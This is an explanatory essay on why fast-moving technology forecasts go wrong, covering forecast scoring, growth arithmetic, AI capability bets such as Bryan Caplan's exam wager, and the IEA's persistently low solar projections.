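# Forecasting fast-moving technology: why two-year predictions are overtaken by events, and how to revise them

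## How forecasts are stated and scored, and what fast growth does to them

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what a technology will be able to do, cost or earn by a given date. Governments use such forecasts to plan power grids, and companies use them to set budgets. The time between making a forecast and the date it is about is called the forecast horizon. Forecasting over a horizon of one to three years is usually manageable if the technology improves at a steady rate, since most of the firms, factories and research programmes that will matter already exist. When the rate changes, forecasts quickly become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the evidence on artificial intelligence (AI), came out in January 2025 and needed two interim updates by November because capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual schedule, according to *Artificial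 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. Driverless cars, for example, arrived years after many of their developers said they would.

### What a checkable forecast contains

The simplest forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no event. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people made predictions about 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median answer was 60%.

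A forecaster predicts a quantity by giving a median and an interval. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the "time horizon" an AI system would reach by the end of the year. This measure, used by the research non-profit METR, is the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra therefore put 60% on the range from about 15 to 40 hours.

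If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the true value. In the AI Digest survey, 87% of the intervals for one test of programming skill did, but only 57.7% of those for AI companies' revenue did. A single question is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, since all the respondents face the same outcome, but a shortfall that large suggests that people were too sure about revenue.

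A forecast also depends on its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is answered. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound similar. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms have to pick concrete, verifiable criteria, which are narrower and so easier to meet. That probably makes the platforms' dates for human-level AI earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

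Even a forecast of a test score needs to be defined carefully, because tests change. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, altered most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the year that the AI Digest's respondents were forecasting. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated AI forecast is a claim about one version of a measurement system, as well as about a curve and a date.

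### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In the form that *ForecastBench* (2024), a forecasting test for AI systems, uses, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. OpenAI did raise its cybersecurity rating, so the median forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had OpenAI left the rating alone, the same forecast would have scored 0.36. Anyone can get 0.25 on every question by always answering 50%, which makes 0.25 the mark to beat.

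Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as stating 50%, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted this property because other scoring systems gave weather forecasters an incentive to predict something other than what they expected.

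*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19. (Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are twice the modern ones.) Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have forecast 30% every time and scored 0.42. That 30% is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. The improvement from 0.42 to 0.19 measures what the forecaster added to it.

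Forecasts of quantities also need a comparison of this kind. The usual ones are the no-change forecast, which predicts that the quantity will stay where it is, and trend extrapolation, which predicts that it will keep changing at its past rate. An expert who beats neither has not contributed much. However, a year's worth of AI questions can all depend on one or two model releases, so a good or bad score may reflect something close to a single event, whereas ten rain forecasts cover ten separate spells of weather.

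### The arithmetic of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, and so has a constant doubling time. If the doubling time is *T* months, then after *t* months a quantity has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}$$

A forecast depends on the doubling time, *T*, which is often uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives two values of *T* for its measure of task length, and a forecaster at the start of 2026 could have defended either. The doubling time was 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and 131 days, a little over four months, for systems released since 2023.

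Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time allows about 3.4 doublings, or roughly 11-fold growth. A four-month doubling time allows six doublings, which is 64-fold. An error of three months in the doubling time has become a sixfold error in the result, and it gets worse with distance:

| Forecast horizon | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
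| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 6 |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14 |

The same error looks milder when stated as a date. Growth of 64-fold takes 42 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster, so a forecaster who assumed the slower rate would be a year and a half late. Because "a year and a half late" and "wrong by a factor of six" can describe the same mistake, it matters whether a forecaster predicted a date or an amount.

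Intervals that look wide can also be narrow when converted into growth rates. When Cotra made the forecast, the leading system had a time horizon of about five hours. Reaching 15 hours by the end of 2026 meant doubling about every eight months, and reaching 40 hours meant doubling about every four and a half months. Steady doubling every four months, which was not an unusual assumption, would have ended near 50 hours, above the range.

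In superexponential growth, the doubling time itself gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first 24 months then bring about four doublings (16-fold growth) and the next 24 bring about seven (128-fold). The doubling times add up to 70 months, so the curve would reach infinity at month 70, and nothing real can follow it for long. There is some sign of speeding up in METR's figures, since the doubling time falls to 89 days for systems released since 2024. But shorter windows contain fewer systems, and changes to METR's set of tasks and testing software were enough to move the since-2023 figure from 165 days to 131. A structural break, meaning a single switch to a faster but steady rate, would also make the estimate fall. Its curve would look like superexponential growth at first, but the two would then diverge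 very fast.

### S-curves, and the trouble with spotting the bend

No quantity grows exponentially for ever. Many follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard version, the logistic curve, obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an exponential in all but name. This creates the difficulty that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out: early data carry plenty of information about *k* and almost none about *L* or about when growth will start to slow. Analysts who fit an S-curve anyway tend to get a turning point close to the present and a ceiling about twice the current level. Some practitioners trust no estimate of the ceiling before the midpoint,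 according to *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review of the field.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the turning point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. The leading systems at that date had time horizons of a little over an hour and a half, so the fit implied a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month the paper came out, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty is very large (5.3 to 66 hours), but even the bottom of the range is above the implied ceiling.

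Ge and colleagues said they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Their claim that the data alone could not settle the matter was reasonable when they made it, but a close fit to past points turned out not to show where the curve would bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that exponentials do end, but not necessarily when somebody is analysing them. Knowing what limits the process, such as the number of people an epidemic can still infect, is a much better guide to the ceiling than the shape of the curve so far.

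### Why percentage scores need a different scale

Many AI forecasts concern scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems, and these scores cannot exceed 100%. Ho and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve over time. They rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, then steeply, then level off when few tasks remain unsolved. Extending a straight line through the percentages therefore predicts too little progress near the bottom of the curve and eventually predicts scores above 100% near the top.

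The usual remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds instead. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds of success from 2:98 to 4:96, which roughly doubles them and adds 0.71 to the log-odds. A rise from 10% to 20% takes the odds from 10:90 to 20:80 and adds 0.81. The two steps are about the same size in log-odds, though the first is two percentage points and the second is ten.

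Extrapolating in log-odds instead of percentages changes forecasts considerably. If a system scores 2% and its successor scores 4% six months later, a straight line through the percentages gives 12% two years after that, while the same pace in log-odds gives 42%. Near 100%, the log-odds forecast is the lower of the two. After a rise from 60% to 80%, a straight line predicts 100% and then an impossible 120%, while the log-odds line predicts 91% and then 97%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes the log-odds transformation among its methods for predicting a model's missing scores from the scores it has. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) models AI's success on workplace tasks as a steady shift in log-odds from one release date to the next.

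The log-odds scale has limits. If some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, the practical ceiling is below 100%; Epoch AI cites error rates of 5 to 10% for SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software faults. The model also only assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal gains in ability, and other S-shaped formulas can fit the same scores equally well, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* stresses. Task length has a similar weakness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not challenge the exponential trend. Log-odds is still the better default for a percentage, because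 a straight line is known to be wrong near 0% and 100%.

### Three ways a forecast is overtaken

A forecast can fail because its starting value was out of date, because the rate of change shifted, or because the thing it measured stopped tracking what mattered. The first two problems occurred together when the AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current pace of sales, expressed per year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

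The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times that figure. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the stated figure, but the total actually grew about 4.8 times during 2025, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4 in the forecast's error. The two errors were nearly equal here, but they would have diverged over a longer horizon. A stale starting value puts a forecast off by the same factor at any horizon, while an error in the growth rate compounds. Misjudging growth by a factor of 1.4 a year for two years would have put the forecast off by a factor of almost 2, on top of the unchanged 1.36. A forecaster who corrects only the starting value (a level revision) and not the growth rate (a rate revision) will soon be behind again.

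Neither correction helps when the measure no longer tracks ability. The most common cause is saturation, when the best systems score too near the top of a benchmark to be told apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is about as far ahead as people use them to forecast. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the new set as nearly saturated. Developers can also train their systems towards a popular test, so that scores rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

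The concept behind a measure can also stop being useful. Cotra doubts that task length will mean much once it reaches several weeks, because most projects of that size are bundles of shorter jobs that a team could divide up. Sometimes the measure itself disappears. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, leaving the question unresolved.

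## An economist's exam bet, and two ways of reasoning about progress

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet that no AI system would earn A grades on at least five of six of his exams by 2029. Within about three months, an AI system earned its first A. Caplan had relied mainly on state-based reasoning, which means predicting from what a technology can and cannot do now. His opponent, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, relied on trajectory-based reasoning, which means predicting from how fast a technology has been changing. Barnett now looks almost certain to win, but trajectory-based reasoning can also fail, and he had already lost money on a different AI bet.

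### The terms and the marks

Alex Tabarrok, a colleague, had assured Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan doubted it, and gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics. He expected a C−, the grade he normally gives students who repeat relevant slogans with little comprehension. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan reported that it scored 31 out of 100, on a scale where a D started at 25, a C at 35, a B at 45 and an A at 60. He knew when marking the answers that an AI had written them, and accepted that readers might suspect him of bias.

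Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan marks the work as if a student had written it. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. The resolution criteria are unusually clear, although Caplan marks the exams himself.

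OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers ran the same exam on it. It scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, published the marks for each question:

| Question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs | 2/10 | 10/10 |
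| Licensing of car mechanics | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| Landsburg on who gains from immigration | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 6/20 | 17/20 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage | 7/20 | 15/20 |
| Total | 31/100 | 73/100 |

GPT-4 improved most on the minimum wage question. Caplan had called most of ChatGPT's answer nonsense, and he called GPT-4's almost perfect. The result on the car mechanics question barely changed, since both answers denied that licensing would definitely raise mechanics' wages, which Caplan treats as a failure to apply basic supply and demand.

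Barnett gave GPT-4 the exam separately and tried to copy Caplan's strict marking. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he reported a score of 66, a narrow A. GPT-4 might have learned the answers from Caplan's January post, which printed them in full, so Caplan tried an exam from a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported on April 3, 2023 that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. That makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

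Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Those expectations imply a probability for the bet. If the AI had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, its chance of at least five As out of six was

$$\frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 11\%$$

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a system that does well on one of Caplan's exams will probably do well on the next. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15%, almost exactly what Barnett's had been before.

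"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote, but he did not concede, because he might still win by luck. That summer, he wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. The bet does not have to be settled before 2029. By Barnett's count, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one, and *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, still showed no losses.

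### What present failures can reveal

Caplan had two arguments for his original forecast. One was that ChatGPT was good at imitating a very weak student. He thought it produced the right phrases without grasping the economics. If so, its low mark reflected a missing ability that greater fluency would not supply. This is state-based reasoning at its strongest, because a trend line doesn't show what a technology lacks or whether current methods can provide it. When someone can identify a specific missing ability and has grounds for thinking that current methods can't provide it, they have one of the better reasons to expect a trend to end.

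Caplan's other argument was a base rate. He claimed that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, though he cited no data. One reader replied that anybody who applies this rule will be right 95% of the time and will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. That is a little unfair, because a base rate is only a starting point and later evidence can outweigh it. A more serious problem is that Caplan's base rate described whether technologies live up to their publicity, but the bet was about exam marks, and a technology can disappoint its investors and still pass exams. A more relevant comparison would have been how much AI's marks on written tests had changed over earlier six-year periods.

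Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a more careful state-based argument in March 2025. Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 against $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. At those odds, the bet made sense only for someone at least 75% confident of winning. Litt reasoned that the models of the time seemed to contain all knowledge, and that a person with that much knowledge would be doing very good mathematics. Since the models were not doing such mathematics, Litt concluded that they had to be missing something.

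This seems right as an account of the models of early 2025. Litt still conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into the bet, after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. No AI-written paper had yet met the bet's standard, but he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt explained that the models had acquired some of the missing abilities much more easily than expected, and could do without others because they were so strong elsewhere. Anyone making a state-based forecast must therefore show that an ability is missing, and also assume that models won't acquire it before the deadline and can't succeed without it.

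Another assumption is that the failure comes from the system and not from the test. Caplan's true-or-false questions led the AI to state its verdict first and its reasons afterwards. One of his readers pointed out that a language model does its reasoning in the text it writes, so reasons given after the verdict cannot improve the verdict. The reader suggested asking for the reasons first. If the reader was right, the original score of 31 understated what ChatGPT could already do in January 2023, before anyone had improved the model.

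A single exam can mislead in either direction. In April 2023 an economist at the University of Rochester gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams, worth 90 marks in total. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that ChatGPT scored zero and GPT-4 scored four. GPT-4 also came top of another economist's class, so neither result settles whether it could "do economics". The Rochester exam gave sceptics new state-based evidence just as Caplan was abandoning his.

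Similar evidence is still appearing about harder work. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on a check of 1,000 economics papers produced by AI agents. All of them contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that human economists are still well ahead. However, these figures are of little use for predicting 2028 without a second set showing how AI-written papers from a year earlier did on the same check.

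### What the trajectory adds

Barnett was surprised that Caplan found a D unimpressive. He noted that ten years earlier, an AI usually could not produce a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared Caplan's reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that ChatGPT was not amazing "for now". This was a fair answer to Aaronson, but it did not address the bet, which was about AI in 2029.

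Trajectory-based reasoning is strongest when the interval between model generations is much shorter than the forecast horizon. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and the bet had six years to run. Even at one major new model every two years, about three more would have arrived before the deadline. Barnett could choose any of them, so Caplan had tested a model that Barnett would never enter. If the bet had lasted only a few weeks, the same test would have been nearly all the evidence anyone needed, and a no-change forecast would have been hard to beat.

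By October 2026 Barnett's options included GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026), Tabarrok, the bet's arbiter, describes its results on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the literature and could run code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Caplan's marking is idiosyncratic, and physics problems with checkable answers differ from economics essays, but it would be surprising if a system like this could not get five As.

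The current state still matters, because a forecast needs a starting point. Caplan measured that with some care, but he didn't measure the rate of progress, which matters more over six years. He could easily have done so by setting the same exam for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Two marks from models more than two years apart would have been a crude basis for a forecast, but they would have shown whether the D came after little improvement or a lot.

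### Choosing the trend

Turning Barnett's comparison with ten years earlier into a forecast also requires a rate of progress, and the result depends heavily on how one calculates that rate. Suppose the best system of 2013 would have scored 1 out of 100. ChatGPT's 31 would then mean a gain of three marks a year. Another six years at that pace would give 49 in 2029, which is a B, so Barnett would lose the bet.

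The same two marks give a different forecast on the log-odds scale, which suits percentage scores better. The log-odds rise from −4.6 to −0.8 over the ten years, or 0.38 a year. After six more years they reach about 1.5, which is a mark of 81 and a comfortable A, so Barnett wins the bet. Even this trend reaches the A boundary of 60 only in early 2026, about three years after GPT-4 did. The 2013 mark is invented, but the example shows that knowing progress had been fast was not enough to decide the bet, because someone could have extrapolated a trend from the same history and taken Caplan's side.

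The choice of horizontal axis also matters. In 2021 the best model solved only about 7% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for strong high school students. The MATH paper, quoted in the blog Planned Obsolescence, observed that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". If that continued, according to the paper, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. By June 2022 the best model solved 50%. The paper's statement was conditional, so this result didn't contradict it, but a reader who took the trend as a forecast would have been badly wrong. A trend in model size holds methods fixed, and researchers were constantly improving them. Forecasting a date requires a trend over time, which includes improvements from every source.

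Barnett had made a mistake of his own over trends. In 2022 he and Besiroglu, who later bet against Litt, wagered that AI would not reach a set of milestones by 2026. Barnett soon conceded. A copy of a prediction-market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, carries his explanation: he had not realised that, on past trends, they should expect to lose unless progress slowed a great deal. He had made a forecast about a fast-moving quantity without extending its recent path, which is the first thing that trajectory-based reasoning requires. (The same page gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the exam bet.)

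Even a well-chosen trend only supports conclusions about what it measures. Caplan accepted that he had been wrong about exams, then made a second bet with Barnett, about economic growth. Barnett wins if, by 2043, gross world product in any year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Caplan offered odds of four to one against this, with stakes of $2,000 and $500 tied to the value of the S&P 500. He argued that shortages, permits and politics would delay the technology's effects, however good it was. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he later compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

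This position is consistent, because high exam marks are evidence about what AI can do, while the growth bet also depends on how quickly the world puts it to use. Caplan (2026) has since written that AI development since 2017 has been much faster than most people expected, though he remains sceptical of its most dramatic consequences. But the argument from bottlenecks needs evidence about how long each bottleneck lasts. Otherwise it could be another case of treating a temporary obstacle as permanent.

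### Why people underestimate exponential growth

A forecaster may choose the right trend and still not extend it far enough. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compounding "exponential growth bias". In the classic experiments, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate a later value intuitively. One series was an imaginary pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach roughly 22,000 five years later.

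Most people's estimates were far too low. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value (for the pollution index, less than about 2,200). The faster the series grew, the more people underestimated it. Wagenaar and Sagaria tried explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand, but this did not improve the estimates. People with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

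Changing the presentation was more useful. In *Inverse Statistics and Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Han Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series so that people saw a quantity shrinking instead of growing. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a fall in land per person. People underestimated the change less when they saw it this way.

Later work found the bias beyond the students who usually volunteer for laboratory studies. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth. About a third behaved as though growth did not compound at all. A simple graphical aid made no difference. People with a stronger bias had also accumulated fewer assets. This is consistent with their underestimating what savings can earn, but the correlation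 does not establish the cause.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the public had an urgent reason to judge exponential growth correctly. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, by Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020), reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020, while cases were rising fast. In the first study, participants perceived the growth as roughly linear. In the other two, instructions to avoid this error raised people's estimates of the virus's growth, and with them support for social distancing. This result is more encouraging for instruction than the one from 1975. The outbreak was real and already in the news, which may have made the lesson easier to apply.

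In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele described the same epidemic in different ways and asked people how much a country would gain by slowing its spread. When asked how many cases this would prevent, most people drastically underestimated the benefit. Describing the speed as a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate reduced the error. Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but counting doublings is much easier than compounding percentages. When Schonger and Sele asked how much time slowing the spread would gain, the median answer was correct.

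Technology forecasters can use both framings. They can count the doublings within the forecast period instead of guessing at the shape of a curve. Asking when a quantity will reach a given level, before asking how large it will be on a given date, should also help. However, the experiments do not establish that forecasters' low predictions come mainly from this bias. Participants extrapolated a pollution index that the experimenters had built to grow exponentially, whereas a forecaster has to judge whether growth will continue and may give a low number after concluding that it will not. One way to tell the difference is to ask separately for the expected doubling time and calculate what it implies. If the result is far above the forecaster's own prediction, the forecaster has either failed to compound the growth or has an unstated reason to expect a slowdown.

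## Solar power forecasts that stayed too low for two decades

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy policy and publishes the yearly *World Energy Outlook*. For about two decades, the report's main scenario showed growth in solar installation stopping almost immediately, but the growth continued each time. Researchers who extrapolated the cost of solar panels came closer, though they also underestimated progress. Solar installation is falling in 2026, so anyone who learned from the IEA's record to trust the trend has now forecast too much installation.

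### Projections and outcomes

Analysts measure solar capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of output in full sunlight. They report both the total in place and the amount added each year. If yearly additions stay constant, the total grows only in a straight line.

In the 2000 edition, the IEA projected a total solar capacity of 18 GW by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual total was more than 700 GW. The 2010 edition projected 180 GW by 2024, but the world reached that level in January 2015, according to an Energy Watch Group report cited in RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. By 2018 the agency was starting from a much higher level, but it still expected yearly additions not to grow and to slip to about 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

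| Edition | Main projection | Outcome | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW | About 40 |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | About 1,880 GW | 10 |
| 2018 | Additions of about 100 GW a year, slipping to 90 GW by 2035 | At least 511 GW added in 2025 | 5 so far |

Estimates of how much solar capacity was added in 2025 vary by source. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) gives 511 GW (pv magazine Australia, 2026, *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025*). The IEA put the figure at 605 GW in April 2026 (pv magazine, 2026, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*) and at 634 GW by November. *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives the highest count, 664 GW. The counts differ partly because some statisticians measure the panels' own output and others measure the smaller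 amount that can reach the grid. A 30% spread would matter a lot in judging a two-year forecast, but it is too small to explain forecasts that were wrong by a factor of five or ten.

The IEA's 2010 projection of 180 GW of solar in 2024 required growth of 11% a year from the roughly 40 GW installed at the end of 2010. Capacity had grown by around 40% a year or more over the previous decade, and it went on to grow by an average of 32% a year. Holding growth at 40% would have given a forecast of about 4,400 GW for 2024, which is 2.4 times too high, but the IEA's projection was too low by a factor of ten. A better revision would have started from the recent growth rate and let it decline gradually.

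The error was much harder to see from one year to the next. Yearly solar additions rose from 50 GW in 2015 to 511 GW in 2025, an average growth rate of about 26% a year. At that rate, a projection of flat additions is too low by a factor of 1.6 after two years, 3.2 after five and 10 after ten. An analyst who checked only the first year or two could attribute each miss to an unusually good year for solar.

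### Why the projected growth stopped

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, using a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA forecasts with actual installations. Each year the IEA made a level revision, raising its starting point to match the latest data, but it never made a rate revision and left the later trend flat.

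The forecasts of yearly installation seem to have stayed flat because they treated policy as the main cause of solar growth, and the main scenario held policy steady. In the 2017 and 2018 editions, that scenario assumed that governments would renew their existing policies as these expired. A second scenario assumed the policies would lapse, and a third assumed governments would adopt more ambitious ones. Compared with letting policies lapse, renewing them nearly doubled projected yearly installation by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised it by about half in the 2018 edition. The more ambitious policies roughly doubled it again.

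Koomey objected that this ignores falling costs. The cost of solar panels had fallen by 20 to 25% each time cumulative production doubled. The world had about 500 GW at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings, and would make panels 40 to 49% cheaper. Buyers who wanted 100 GW a year at the old price would presumably want more at the lower one. Even a government with a fixed annual subsidy budget would get more panels for its money.

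Limits inside the IEA's model might explain the result. Koomey suspected, but did not show, that the model capped the share of electricity from weather-dependent sources. In 1999, he and his colleagues had found such caps in a US government energy model, where the caps held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. Power grids do have trouble absorbing large amounts of solar, but that is a reason for growth to slow later, not to stop immediately as the IEA projected.

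### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The IEA replies that it never made these predictions. In *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), the agency says its Outlook presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Its main scenario explores where governments' policies would lead. In *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, Evans (2026) explains that the current version, the stated policies scenario, includes firmly developed policies even if they are not yet in force, while a more cautious scenario includes only policies already adopted.

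This is a reasonable way to use a model. A projection of how much solar will be installed under current policies is wrong only if those policies stay in place and installation still differs from the projection. After many of these editions, governments, above all China's, adopted stronger solar policies, which the IEA had not tried to predict.

Critics answered that policy could not account for errors this large. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, noted that the editions of 2002 to 2010 had forecast additions of 1 to 5 GW in 2015, when the real figure was 50 GW. Unearthed argued that the technology had improved tenfold but policy ambition had not. It offered no measure of policy ambition, so this is more an assertion than a test. The repetition of the error is harder to excuse, because if governments strengthen their policies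 every year, an analyst can eventually predict that too, or at least publish a scenario in which it happens.

Two other parts of the record are more damaging, because the IEA's reply doesn't cover them. The first is a separate series on renewables, which the agency does call a forecast, for instance in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. Those forecasts had also run far below actual installation, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019). The second is the Outlook's net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a climate target, so existing policies do not limit it. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition of the Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarised their review in a column for pv magazine. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, solar additions peak at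 657 GW a year in 2040. The world added 593 GW in 2024, two years after the IEA published that scenario.

Research firms with no scenarios to defend also forecast too little solar. In 2019 BloombergNEF predicted that the world would install between 124 and 157 GW in 2021. By late 2021 it had raised the range to 160 to 209 GW, entirely above its original forecast. Wood Mackenzie expected additions to level off at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry passed that almost immediately. Both examples come from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The IEA's policy assumptions therefore can't fully explain the low forecasts. Many analysts apparently found it safer to predict a plateau than to assume that recent growth would continue.

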